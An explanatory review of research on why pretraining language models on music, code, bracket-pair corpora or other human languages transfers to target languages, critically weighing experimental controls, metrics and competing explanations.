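# Which Properties of Pretraining Data Make Transfer Work

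## Pretraining, transfer and the rival explanations

Pretraining means training a neural network on one body of data, the source data, before training or testing it on another, the target data. Transfer is any gain on the target data that comes from training on the source data. It is easy to explain why a network trained on English Wikipedia later classifies English film reviews well, since the two share words, facts and grammar. It is harder to explain a result in *Learning Music Helps You Read* (Papadimitriou and Jurafsky, 2020), where a network trained on piano scores later predicted Spanish better than one trained on random Spanish words.

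Researchers have since reported gains from pretraining on bracket strings, nonsense words and cellular automata, but they disagree on the cause. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) describes two views in this dispute. One is that the early training teaches a network computations it can reuse. The other is that it only puts the network's weights in a state that is easier to train from.

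### Tokens, networks and training

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or other symbols from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Piano music becomes tokens once someone writes its notes, timing and volume as a single sequence. The model stores a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers (the body), and an output layer turns the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the weights, which are the numbers in all these parts.

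In next-token prediction, the network receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token. In masked prediction, it receives a passage with some tokens blanked out and predicts them from the words on both sides.

Two designs recur in this literature, the LSTM (long short-term memory network) and the Transformer. An LSTM reads one token at a time and must store whatever it may need later in a memory of fixed size. A Transformer keeps a vector for every position and moves information between positions through attention heads. For each position, a head assigns weights that sum to one across the positions it can access, then adds in the weighted average of their contents. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers between the attention layers process each position separately. An LSTM therefore has to carry an open bracket in its memory, while a Transformer can access the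 bracket's position directly, so a finding about one design need not hold for the other.

Fine-tuning continues the training on target data, and freezing holds some of the weights fixed during fine-tuning. In the frozen-network test, which Papadimitriou and Jurafsky introduced, the experimenter trains a network on source data, freezes everything except the word embeddings, retrains those on the target language and measures how well the network predicts that language. The new embeddings can encode which words behave alike but not how to connect one word to another, so that ability has to come from the source data.

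Most recent experiments don't freeze any weights. For example, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, train a model briefly on a formal language and then run ordinary pretraining on natural text, a procedure known as pre-pretraining. The baseline skips the brief phase. If the experimenter resets the optimizer between phases, the two runs differ only in the weights from which ordinary pretraining starts. This design tests whether training on the source data gives a good starting point. The frozen-network test is about whether the computation learned from that data is usable unchanged, so a source could pass either test and fail the other.

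### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

The loss of a next-token model on a text of *T* tokens is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, its loss is ln 4, about 1.39. Its perplexity is 4, the same as if it were guessing uniformly among four tokens each time. A model that alternates between 1/2 and 1/8 also has a perplexity of 4, because the loss averages the logarithms of the probabilities. Lower perplexity is better, and guessing uniformly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a perplexity of 50,000.

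Perplexity depends on how the text is tokenized. Say the tokens in this example are four bytes long, and a second tokenizer splits each of them in half. A model that gives each half a probability of 1/2 assigns the text the same total probability as before, yet its perplexity is 2 instead of 4. Bits per byte removes this discrepancy by dividing the total loss, measured in bits (base-2 logarithms), by the number of bytes. The original model has a loss of 2 bits per 4-byte token and the second has a loss of 1 bit per 2-byte token, so both score 0.5 bits per byte.

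The choice of measure also changes how large a gain looks. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, point out that perplexity shows larger relative differences than bits per byte because it is an exponential. For example, when perplexity falls from 20 to 19, a 5% improvement, the loss falls from 3.00 to 2.94, and both the loss and bits per byte improve by the same proportion, under 2%.

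Token efficiency is the fraction of training saved. Hu and colleagues give the example of a model that needs 10,000 steps on natural text to reach a certain loss, and another that reaches the same loss after 500 steps on a formal language and 6,000 on natural text. The saving is 1 − 6,500/10,000, or 35%.

### Four basic corpora

Much of the evidence comes from artificial corpora that differ in one respect. Each number in the samples below is a token's frequency rank. In the last two rows, two occurrences of the same number form a pair.

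| Corpus | Sample | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 31872 904 47115 22650 8391 40027 15 36208 11946 29553 | Every token is equally likely at every position |
| Zipfian random | 212 1 5180 3 18407 46 27 1 705 1333 | Common tokens come up more often; positions are independent |
| Nested pairs | 7 2 2 31 1 1 31 7 4 4 | Only the most recently opened pair may close |
| Crossing pairs | 7 2 31 7 1 2 4 31 4 1 | Every pair closes, in any order |

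"Zipfian" refers to Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency in natural text is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank. Ri and Tsuruoka (2022), in *Pretraining with Artificial Language*, use the plain form, with probability proportional to 1/rank. In their vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the most common token fills about 9% of all positions, compared with 0.003% under uniform sampling. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, make probability proportional to 1/(rank + 2.7), which fits human languages more closely.

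Two pairs cross if one opens inside the other and closes outside it. If one pair is at positions *i* and *j*, and a pair that opens later is at *k* and *l*, they cross when *i* < *k* < *j* < *l* and nest when *i* < *k* < *l* < *j*. A nested-pairs corpus contains no crossings, and a generator can produce it with a stack, opening a new pair or closing the top one at each step. A crossing-pairs corpus can contain crossings but need not. In the last row of the table, the 7 and 2 pairs cross, while the 4 pair nests inside the 1 pair.

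Depending on the paper, nested pairs are called NEST or *k*-Dyck, where *k* is the number of bracket types, and crossing pairs are called CROSS, "flat" or *k*-Shuffle Dyck. Hu and colleagues give ( [ { } ] ) as an example of *k*-Dyck and ( [ { ] ) } as an example of *k*-Shuffle Dyck. Some corpora use the same token to open and close a pair, as in the table. Others use different tokens, so the network must learn which closer belongs to which opener. Ri and Tsuruoka consider this second kind of pair closer to language, where *I* goes with *am*, not with another *I*.

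### What might transfer

The simplest candidate explanation is *token frequencies*. In every human language, a few words are very common and most are rare, and a network already adapted to that skew might learn a new language faster. If this explains transfer, random text with a Zipfian token distribution should help about as much as structured data.

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that masked-prediction models succeed mostly because they capture *word co-occurrence*, or which words appear together, including patterns over more than two words. If so, shuffling the words inside each sentence should do little harm, since the same words still appear together, while drawing each word independently from the whole corpus should do a great deal of harm.

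Another tradition attributes transfer to *syntactic similarity*, holding that a source language helps to the extent that its grammar resembles the target's. It predicts that the more grammatical features a language shares with Spanish, such as the order of verb and object, the better it will prepare a network for Spanish, even if the two languages share no tokens.

*Pairwise dependencies* are a much simpler kind of structure. Chiang and Lee (2021), in *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models*, call a dependency between two tokens explicit if knowing one of them tells you the other. If transfer comes from practice at tracking such dependencies, crossing pairs should work as well as nested ones, and both should easily beat random text with the same token frequencies. The rival view is that *nesting* matters, and it draws on the linguistic theory that recursion (phrases inside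 phrases) is the core of human language. Its simple form predicts that nested pairs will transfer better than crossing ones. Hu and colleagues hold a modified form, in which a good source language must have hierarchical structure and Transformers must be able to learn it in a way that generalizes to longer strings. They count *k*-Shuffle Dyck as hierarchical despite its crossings, so better transfer from crossing pairs does not refute their view.

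Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) propose in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* that useful source data train a network to retrieve items from far back in its context. If so, transfer gains should track scores on recall tests, such as repeating a list of nouns seen earlier, rather than scores on judging whether sentences are grammatical. Source tasks with no grammar should also work. One example is the Set task in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (Wu, Li and Liang, 2022), in which the network deletes repeated tokens, turning *a a c b a b* into *a c b*.

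A known mechanism, the induction circuit, fits the retrieval account. It consists of two attention heads. In the sequence *a b c a b*, a head in an early layer adds to the vector at *c* the information that the previous token was *b*. At the final *b*, a head in a later layer uses that information to attend to *c* and predict it as the next token. The circuit works the same way whatever the tokens mean.

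Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, argue that transfer comes from *generic computation of suitable complexity*. A neural cellular automaton is a grid of cells that a single randomly initialized network updates step by step. Each sequence in their corpus follows its own hidden rule, which the model has to work out from context to predict what comes next. On this view, transfer should depend on the complexity of the data rather than its resemblance to language, and the best level of complexity may differ between targets. They report that code benefits from simpler automata than web text does.

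The deflationary account is that pretraining helps by providing *better-conditioned starting weights*. Training can go badly because the initial random numbers are too large or too small, and any early phase of training might repair that. Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021) suggested this in *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, after getting large gains from documents made of random three-letter words. If the account is right, crude statistics of the weights should carry much of the benefit, and a better random start should remove the rest. Wu and colleagues drew random weights that matched only the means and standard deviations of a network pretrained on synthetic data, which closed 39% of the gap between a random start and natural pretraining. In *Procedural Pretraining*, however, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on small algorithmic tasks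 dropped dramatically when they shuffled the pretrained weights within each layer, which destroys any pattern in the weights without changing their magnitudes.

These accounts overlap, and a single corpus rarely isolates one of them. For example, crossing pairs of repeated tokens contain pairwise dependencies, but predicting the second token in a pair also requires retrieving the first. A gain from pretraining on such a corpus therefore supports the dependency and retrieval accounts equally.

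### Controls

How far an experiment can separate the explanations depends mostly on its comparison runs.

A structureless corpus keeps the tokens and their frequencies but removes the links between them. It is the obvious control, but it can mislead. Ri and Tsuruoka found that networks pretrained on uniform or Zipfian random text, especially LSTMs, did worse than networks with frozen random weights. Training on independent tokens rewards a network for ignoring context. Beating a network trained on random text may therefore partly reflect damage to that network, and this concern applies to the piano comparison, whose only lower baselines were random corpora. An untrained network is therefore needed as a second baseline. In their 2023 paper, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky added another, a corpus that repeats each run of ten random tokens once, to test how much a minimal link between tokens helps.

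Separate vocabularies rule out help from shared words. In the 2020 experiments, the English "Chile" and the Spanish "Chile" were different tokens. Fittschen and colleagues go further and reset the embeddings, the output layer and the tokenizer between stages, so any benefit must come from the body of the model.

Training a control model on natural text for the same number of steps shows whether the unusual data add anything beyond extra training. Hu et al. and Yamaguchi et al. both use 500 steps on held-out natural text for this control. Researchers usually restart the optimizer and learning-rate schedule after those steps, but Stern et al. found that the restart worsened the control's final loss, and they recommend one unbroken schedule for it.

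A related choice is whether the synthetic phase counts toward a shared compute budget. An additive comparison adds the synthetic phase to a fixed amount of natural text. A compute-matched comparison fixes the total compute, so every synthetic step displaces some natural text. A method can therefore outperform the baseline when the synthetic phase is extra but underperform it when total compute is matched.

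A well-chosen initialization helps avoid a weak baseline. When Stern and colleagues reproduced a cellular-automaton experiment, they first recovered a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. They then reduced the standard deviation of the initial embeddings from 1 to 0.02. That change alone improved the baseline by 9.0%, and the advantage of the synthetic data disappeared.

Finally, an experiment needs several random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's starting weights and often the order of its data. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, trained each configuration three times and often saw a gain in one run and a decline in another. They also note that the field's best-known figure, Hu and colleagues' 33% reduction in training tokens for a model with a billion weights, came from one run.

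## Music, program code and matched symbols as training data

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky ran their frozen-network test on a language model with three LSTM layers. For each source, they trained the model until its loss stopped falling, then froze those layers and fitted new word embeddings to Spanish. The scores are comparable because every source had the same Spanish target. They ran each source with five random seeds.

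The music was 172 hours of classical piano, encoded with only 310 distinct tokens. The code was Java, with comments removed to keep out English prose. The random corpora used the Spanish vocabulary, and the Zipfian one also matched the frequencies of Spanish words.

| Source data | Tokens (millions) | Spanish perplexity | Loss | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 100 | 513.66 | 6.24 | −2% |
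| Zipfian random | 100 | 493.15 | 6.20 | 0% |
| Piano music | 23 | 256.15 | 5.55 | 29% |
| Nested pairs | 100 | 170.98 | 5.14 | 47% |
| Crossing pairs | 100 | 170.30 | 5.14 | 47% |
| Java code | 9.5 | 139.11 | 4.94 | 56% |
| Spanish | 100 | 52.33 | 3.96 | 100% |

The last column shows how much of the gap in loss between the Zipfian baseline and Spanish each source closes. The gap is 6.20 − 3.96 = 2.24, and music lowers the loss by 0.66, which is 29% of it. In raw perplexity the effects look much larger, with music closing 54% of the gap and code 80%.

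Token frequencies explain very little of the transfer. Switching from uniform to Spanish frequencies lowered the loss by 0.04, while music lowered it by 0.66, even though its tokens and frequencies look nothing like those of Spanish. Code did best among the sources that aren't human languages, but it helped less than Turkish (118.45), the least helpful human language in the same study.

### What the tie between nested and crossing pairs means

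Music and code are both recursive, so recursion was an obvious possible explanation for the gains, especially given its place in the linguistic theory that Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch proposed in 2002. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky tested this explanation using their two corpora of paired symbols.

At each step, the generator for nested pairs opens a pair with probability 0.4 and closes one with probability 0.6. The generator for crossing pairs draws a symbol and a distance *d*, then writes the symbol at the current position and again *d* positions later, without regard to any other pair. The resulting corpus closely resembles the Zipfian random corpus, except that each symbol appears twice, a change that lowered perplexity from 493 to 170.

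The matched symbols in the crossing corpus don't follow a stack order, so a network can't have learned recursion from them. But training on that corpus prepared the LSTM for Spanish just as well as training on the nested corpus did, so recursion wasn't necessary for a gain of that size.

The network trained on nested pairs may still have learned the nesting, since two networks can reach the same perplexity in different ways. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky point to earlier work in which LSTMs did learn stack-based languages. They interpret their results to mean that handling hierarchy is about as useful to an LSTM as being able to look back at one relevant earlier token.

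Their claim that recursion is also *sufficient* for the gain is harder to accept, because a nested corpus is full of matched pairs. The crossing corpus suggests that practice with pairs alone accounts for 47% of the gap, so the nesting may have added nothing. Showing that recursion is sufficient would require a corpus with recursion but no matched pairs, and neither corpus meets that condition.

The tie has another weakness as evidence, because the two corpora differ in the distances between paired symbols as well as in nesting. With a closing probability of 0.6, most nested pairs close at the next position, and the average distance is five. The distances in the crossing corpus came from a Spanish treebank, a collection of sentences annotated with which word depends on which, so that corpus contained a statistic of the target language. Perhaps nesting does help, and the Spanish distances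 made up for its absence. An experiment would have to give both corpora the same distances to rule this out.

### How much rests on the design

The corpora differ greatly in length. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky argue that this can only strengthen their result, since music and code beat random baselines that had four to ten times as many tokens. They would be right if extra random text were harmless, but Ri and Tsuruoka found that random text can harm an LSTM, so a longer random corpus might make a weaker baseline.

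The unequal lengths also make it unsafe to rank music, code and pairs against each other, and so does music's tiny vocabulary. Spanish was the only target language, and both the word frequencies and the pair distances came from it, so it's unclear whether another language would produce the same order.

A more serious worry is that almost nobody uses pretrained networks this way. Practitioners use Transformers, and they usually let all the weights change. Chiang and Lee (2020), in *Pre-Training a Language Model Without Human Language*, tried the same comment-free Java corpus under those conditions. They pretrained a Transformer of 110 million parameters by masked prediction, then fine-tuned all of it on eight English tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of sentence classification and sentence similarity. The average scores were:

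| Pretraining data | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.54 |
| Amino acid sequences | 0.55 |
| Java code | 0.56 |
| Uniform random | 0.58 |
| Zipfian random | 0.59 |
| Nested pairs | 0.66 |
| Kannada (a language of southern India) | 0.67 |
| English | 0.72 |

Java had been the best non-human source but now scored below random tokens. Nested pairs kept their advantage and scored close to a human language. The benefit the LSTM got from code therefore doesn't carry over to every network and training method.

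Besides freezing, the architecture, the training objective and the target task also changed. When Chiang and Lee retrained the embeddings and output layer on English before fine-tuning, most sources improved slightly and Java improved the most. The frozen-network test includes a similar realignment for every source. Java's poor score may therefore come partly from badly matched embeddings, with something useful still present in the rest of the network.

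The number of distinct tokens mattered too. Nested pairs scored 0.66 with 5,000 distinct tokens, 0.60 with 500, and 0.54 with 50, which is no better than skipping pretraining. Copying the 50 trained embeddings over the unused ones raised the 50-token score to 0.62. These results suggest that a music corpus with 310 tokens starts at a disadvantage unrelated to its structure, although retraining all the embeddings, as in the frozen-network test, should reduce it.

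These averages depend heavily on STS-B, a task that involves rating how similar two sentences are. Nested pairs scored 0.76 on it and Zipfian random text 0.38. Without it, the advantage of nested pairs over Zipfian text shrinks from about seven points to about two. Chiang and Lee also fine-tuned with a single seed, so the small differences at the bottom of the table, including Java's deficit against random text, could be noise.

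### Music again, with Transformers

In *Listen and Chant Before You Read*, Nomura (2026) again used piano music, this time to train small Transformers. The models first learned from the same collection of performances, with each note encoded as four tokens: its position in the bar, pitch, duration and loudness. Nomura then replaced the embeddings with new random ones for English, kept all the other weights, and trained the whole model on Wikipedia text without freezing any of it. A longer version added a stage of training on English poetry between the music and the Wikipedia text.

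These networks are extremely small. The smallest has vectors of 16 numbers and about 33,000 weights, not counting the English embeddings, which add some 800,000 more. The perplexities after three passes through the Wikipedia text, averaged over five seeds, were:

| Training before the prose | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 423.0 |
| Real piano music, 12,000 chunks | 373.2 |
| Rule-generated music, 36,000 chunks | 371.5 |
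| Real piano music, 36,000 chunks, then poetry | 349.0 |
| None, but five passes through the prose | 367.3 |

So music helps a Transformer whose weights can change, at least early in training. Real music alone improves perplexity by 11.8%, which corresponds to a reduction of about 2% in loss.

The comparison with artificial music is the most informative. Nomura's generator picked a scale, wrote a short motif, and repeated, transposed or varied it, with no harmony or long-range plan. Pretraining on this music worked as well as pretraining on music by the great composers. Nomura takes this to mean that real music is more efficient, since it needed a third of the data. But in a single-seed run with 36,000 chunks of each, the artificial music did slightly better (370.7 against 375.4). This gives little reason to think that anything specifically musical is responsible for the transfer.

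It is hard to say what else might be responsible, because Nomura included no control with shuffled or random music tokens. The four token types always come in the same order, and the network learned that order almost perfectly. Training on such a simple cycle could account for part of the gain, as could a general improvement in the weights. Nomura also reports that the trained network put 89.5% of its attention on tokens more than eight positions back, and interprets this as specialization for long-range dependencies. But a head that spread its attention evenly over a full window of 256 tokens would already put about 85% there.

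Three further gaps affect the larger claims:

- **No run had poetry and prose without music.** The poetry is English text in the same vocabulary as the prose, so one would expect it to help anyway. Without that run, the 17.5% improvement from the full sequence can't be divided between music and extra English.
- **The "compute-matched" control leaves out the music phase.** It gives the baseline five passes through the prose, about 14,210 batches, to match the roughly 14,600 batches of poetry and prose. The music phase lasted at least 21 passes under its stopping rule, which would be more than 40,000 further batches of the same size. Music batches are cheaper, since the output layer covers 160 tokens instead of 50,257, but they aren't free. Note also that two more passes through the prose (367.3) did more for the baseline than music did (373.2).
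- **All the seeds share one music model.** The five seeds vary only what happens afterwards, so the reported significance doesn't cover the luck of the music training.

Nomura tested whether the gain fades. With vectors of 64 numbers and five seeds, networks trained with music and poetry levelled off at a perplexity of 113.0, against 119.7 for networks trained with neither. This doesn't establish the "irreducible" benefit of music that Nomura claims, because this test also lacked the poetry control. Training also stopped once a pass improved perplexity by less than 2.5%, so the baseline may still have been catching up.

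### Code in the training mixture

Music is still rarely used to train language models, but developers routinely train on code, even for models that aren't meant to write programs. Code made up 4.5% of the training data for Meta's Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3, according to *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025). Studies of these mixtures use larger models and more varied tests than the frozen-network experiments. However, because the models train on code and natural text together, the results show the effect of a given share of code, and only indirectly what the network carried over from it.

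Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, varied the share of code in two ways. In the competitive setting, they kept the total at 132 billion tokens and replaced up to 90% of the web text with code. In the additive setting, they kept all 132 billion tokens of web text and added up to as many tokens of code. They trained 374-million-parameter models with five seeds per mixture. For the additive setting, they also trained text-only models on the same total number of tokens.

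Code helped most when the model had to produce formal output. In the COGS task, the model translates sentences such as *A hedgehog ate the cake* into logical notation, and the test sentences combine familiar words and constructions in new ways. On the hardest cases in a simplified version of this task, the fitted line rises by 14.7 percentage points between no code and all code in the competitive setting, and by 16.5 in the additive setting.

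Petty and colleagues found that the gain from code came from putting the right words in the right roles. Code made almost no difference to how many outputs had balanced parentheses, so learning to close brackets doesn't explain the gain. This is some of the better evidence that code teaches more than surface form, though balanced parentheses are a crude measure of well-formedness.

Arithmetic also improved, especially with longer numbers. In the competitive setting, it peaked at 40% to 50% code and then tended to decline. Performance fell on general knowledge and on tasks about the language itself, such as turning English sentences into the passive, finding the shared meaning in *pyre* and *pyrotechnics*, or working out what an indirect answer implies. On the passive task in the additive setting, text-only models trained on the same total number of tokens beat the mixed ones, so an extra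 token of code was less useful for that task than an extra token of text.

Petty and colleagues also looked at BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, excluding those about code. On its multiple-choice tasks in the competitive setting, more code significantly raised the top quarter of the task trends and increased the spread between tasks, but it didn't significantly change the average. It would therefore be too broad to say that code improves reasoning.

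#### Keeping track of what changed

The ability to follow a sequence of changes plausibly depends on training on code, because writing or predicting the next line of a program requires keeping track of what a variable holds after several assignments. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, tested this ability by giving models a description of what seven boxes contain, followed by up to twelve operations, such as removing the car from Box 0 and putting in a plane. The model then has to list the final contents.

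The researchers compared publicly available models with versions trained further on code. The code versions of DeepSeek and of Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters did clearly better than their base models on questions about boxes whose contents had changed. Gains were small for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and for Google's Gemma.

The distinction between changed and unchanged boxes bears on the retrieval account of transfer. For an unchanged box, the model only needs to copy an earlier phrase. The largest Llama 2 could already do that nearly perfectly, and code training still improved its answers for changed boxes. Retrieving one earlier item wouldn't be enough for those, because the model also has to combine the initial contents with later operations.

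However, the code versions had also had more training, with about 500 billion additional tokens for Llama 2 and 2 trillion for DeepSeek. No model in the comparison received the same amount of additional ordinary text. Further training on mathematics brought no consistent benefit, but this is weak evidence that code is special, because the mathematical datasets were smaller, in some cases vastly so, and several of the mathematics models had started from code models. Kim and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call for controlled training experiments.

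#### Reasoning and knowledge

Aryabumi and colleagues did control the training. They trained models of 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, with shares of code from 0% to 100%. Changes relative to the model without code were as follows:

| Share of code | Natural-language reasoning | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | roughly maintained | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

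The loss of knowledge is expected, since a model can't learn facts from text it never receives. But models kept their reasoning scores even without most of their ordinary text, so code must have supplied something the text would otherwise have provided.

The order of the data also mattered. A model trained first on code and then mostly on text did 8.8% better on reasoning than a text-only model. This order is closer to pre-pretraining, though here the first phase is as long as the second.

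Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, dispute that code itself improves reasoning. They sorted a corpus of 10 trillion tokens into seven domains and separated "pure" code, meaning executable programs without comments, from material that mixes code with explanation. They then replaced only the pure code with more of everything else. The model trained with pure code was much better at programming than the one trained without it, but on average 14.38% worse at mathematics. Its scores on elementary word problems hardly differed (+0.4% on GSM8K), while its scores on harder benchmarks fell by a relative 22.64% on MATH and 47.16% on OlympiadBench.

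Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier studies credited code with benefits that came from the mixed material. This fits with how Aryabumi and colleagues built their text-only corpus, since they removed both GitHub and StackExchange, a site where people explain code to each other. The model without code also saw more mathematics, because "everything else" filled the space left by code. This alone could raise its scores on hard problems, so the result doesn't show that pure code interferes with mathematics.

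Studies agree somewhat more about everyday physical situations. Zhao and colleagues found that code lowered scores by 2.11% on PIQA, which asks about practical uses of objects, and by 2.39% on HellaSwag, which asks what happens next in a described scene. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports that, in models with a billion parameters, the share of code correlates negatively with scores on both benchmarks (−0.77 and −0.94) and positively with scores on questions about social situations (0.51). These correlations are based on only three code shares (25%, 35% and 45%), so they show little beyond the direction of the relationship.

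### Separating structure from content

Raising the share of code changes many things at once. The training data contains more nesting, matched symbols and names that refer back to earlier lines. It also contains more arithmetic, worked-out procedures and, unless someone removes them, English comments. The added code displaces prose if the training budget is fixed and means more training if the budget grows. Any of these changes could produce a gain. Jiang and colleagues presume that code helps because of its recursive and compositional patterns, but they acknowledge that the mechanism is poorly understood.

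Comments are a complication. Petty and colleagues left them in and speculated that pairing a block of code with a description of what it does might be especially useful. Some of Aryabumi and colleagues' results suggest the same. They took training data made up only of web code and replaced 15% of it with GitHub issues, StackExchange threads and notebooks, which improved reasoning by 6.3%. However, replacing 10% with synthetic, formally verified programming problems improved it by 9%, so the quality of the code matters as well.

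A cleaner method is to damage the code selectively. In *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage Affect Downstream Logical...*, Uchiyama, Kojima and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on several versions of their Python data. One had no comments. Another also had its variable names shuffled among positions, which preserves the grammar but destroys the links between uses of a variable. In a third, the names were replaced with random strings. They then gave the models logic problems with three possible answers: proved, disproved or unknown.

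Models trained on ordinary Python scored 0.34, those trained on Python without comments 0.23, and those trained on the two versions with altered names 0.00. These scores don't support Uchiyama and colleagues' conclusion that models learn from the dependencies in code as well as its grammar. With three possible answers, guessing would score about 0.34, and a score of zero means that the model failed to produce a valid answer. Models trained on web text also scored zero, in at least some cases because they repeated the prompt instead of choosing an answer. The experiment mostly measured the ability to answer in the right format, and models lost that ability completely whether the names had their English removed or the dependencies were scrambled.

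In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) altered the code used for fine-tuning instead of pretraining, so their models could do the tasks. Across 3,331 experiments, changes to layout and syntax usually hurt more than changes to names, keywords and comments, particularly for mathematics and programming. This suggests that structure matters more than content. But the structural changes included rewriting programs as pseudocode or flowcharts, and on tasks other than writing code, those versions often matched or beat the original. A model seems not to need the exact syntax as long as the steps of the procedure remain visible. Because all of these models were already pretrained, the result concerns which features of code a pretrained model can use, and it may not hold for a network that starts from random weights.

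Zhao and colleagues also looked for the structure of code in data that isn't code. They trained a simple classifier to tell code from other text, ran it on their mathematical corpus, and kept the passages it scored as code-like, which tended to have indented lines, more symbols and more explicit steps. They then substituted these passages for other mathematical text, keeping the total amount of mathematics the same. Average scores in mathematics rose by 17.56%, with a gain of 47.78% on OlympiadBench and a loss of 6.29% on the easier GSM8K, while programming scores fell by only about 1%. Holding the amount of mathematics fixed removes the problem with their code experiment and makes this the strongest evidence in the group that organization matters apart from programming content. However, the selected passages were about five times as long as the mathematical text they were compared with and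 showed more steps of working, so the model might have benefited from longer and more complete solutions, however they were laid out.

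## Syntactic similarity between human languages

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky found that pretraining an LSTM on any of the human languages they tried transferred to Spanish better than pretraining on Java, but some languages transferred much better than others. If syntactic similarity explains these differences, the ranking of the languages should follow their grammatical distance from Spanish.

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky checked this with the frozen-network test, using 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of twelve languages. They measured syntactic distance with the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), a database in which linguists record grammatical features of languages, such as whether the verb comes before the object and whether a word like *very* comes before or after the adjective. WALS had entries on 49 syntactic features for all twelve languages, and a language's distance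 from Spanish is the number of these features on which the two differ.

| Source language | Distance from Spanish | Spanish perplexity | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0 | 52.33 | 100% |
| Italian | 0 | 67.21 | 89% |
| Portuguese | 3 | 61.25 | 93% |
| English | 4 | 85.30 | 78% |
| Romanian | 5 | 85.14 | 78% |
| Russian | 9 | 100.56 | 71% |
| German | 10 | 102.42 | 70% |
| Finnish | 13 | 110.92 | 67% |
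| Basque | 15 | 108.57 | 67% |
| Korean | 18 | 118.23 | 64% |
| Turkish | 23 | 118.45 | 64% |
| Japanese | 23 | 108.48 | 68% |

As with music and code, the last column measures the gap in loss between Zipfian random text and Spanish.

Among the Indo-European languages, perplexity rises almost linearly with distance, which accounts for 83% of the variation (R² = 0.83). For all the languages together, R² is 0.78. Using the logarithm of perplexity lowers these values slightly, to 0.79 and 0.73.

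The relationship levels off for distant languages. Japanese differs from Spanish on ten more features than Finnish does, yet pretraining on Japanese transferred slightly better. Across the five languages outside the Indo-European family, distance accounts for only about 10% of the variation in average perplexity. Most of the correlation therefore comes from the difference between Spanish's relatives and the other languages.

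### Grammar, ancestry and subject matter

That contrast is a problem for the syntactic explanation, because related languages share much more than grammar. Sorting the eleven foreign sources into Romance, other Indo-European and unrelated languages, without using the 49 features, accounts for about 85% of the variation in their average perplexities, compared with 77% for a linear fit on the distances. The grouping has one more free parameter, which slightly favors it, but ancestry clearly predicts these results at least as well as syntax does.

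The feature counts also rank Italian and Portuguese in the wrong order. Italian matches Spanish on all 49 features and Portuguese matches it on only 46, yet Portuguese did better. The atlas may be too coarse to compare such closely related languages, and Papadimitriou and Jurafsky warn against using it for fine distinctions.

The separate vocabularies ruled out help from shared words, but three other differences could make a distant language a worse source, whatever its syntax. A Portuguese verb often covers the same range of meanings as its Spanish cognate, so the two appear in similar contexts even though their tokens differ. Wikipedia editors in neighboring countries probably also write about similar subjects. Finnish and Turkish express in one long word what Spanish expresses in several, so more of their words probably fell outside the model's vocabulary of 50,000.

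A larger sample of languages only partly helps separate the effects of grammar and ancestry. *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve, 2025) compared several measures of similarity across 263 languages. Its two measures of grammatical similarity, which draw on different databases, had a correlation of 0.61 with each other, and one of them correlated nearly as strongly with ancestry, at 0.56. With measures this noisy, a regression can't cleanly attribute an effect to grammar rather than ancestry.

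Other results suggest that syntactic distance is often a proxy for something else. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) tests how well three kinds of distance between languages predict how much fine-tuning a language model in one language improves it in another. Syntactic distance had the strongest association with improvement, but the association was also significant for distance in phonology, the way languages organize their sounds. A model trained on text gets only indirect evidence of sound, through spelling, so shared ancestry or region seems a more likely cause of the phonological association.

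The other result comes from *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026), which studied models trained on English translations from various languages. A model trained on translations from one language predicted translations from another better when the two original languages had similar syntax. This correlation appeared even though all the text was in English. The translators may have carried over some of the original word order, or the original corpora may have covered similar topics.

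### Editing a language to change one property

A more direct approach is to change only one property of a language. Most experiments of this kind use BERT, Google's masked-prediction Transformer. A multilingual version, trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, can learn a task from English examples and then do it in other languages, even though its training data didn't mark which sentences were translations of each other.

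In these experiments, unlike in the frozen-network test, the researcher pretrains one network on *both* languages, fine-tunes it on a task in the first, and tests it on the same task in the second. The network transfers skill at the task from one language to the other, so the results concern what helps a network represent two languages in the same way. They are only indirect evidence about whether one language is good preparation for learning another.

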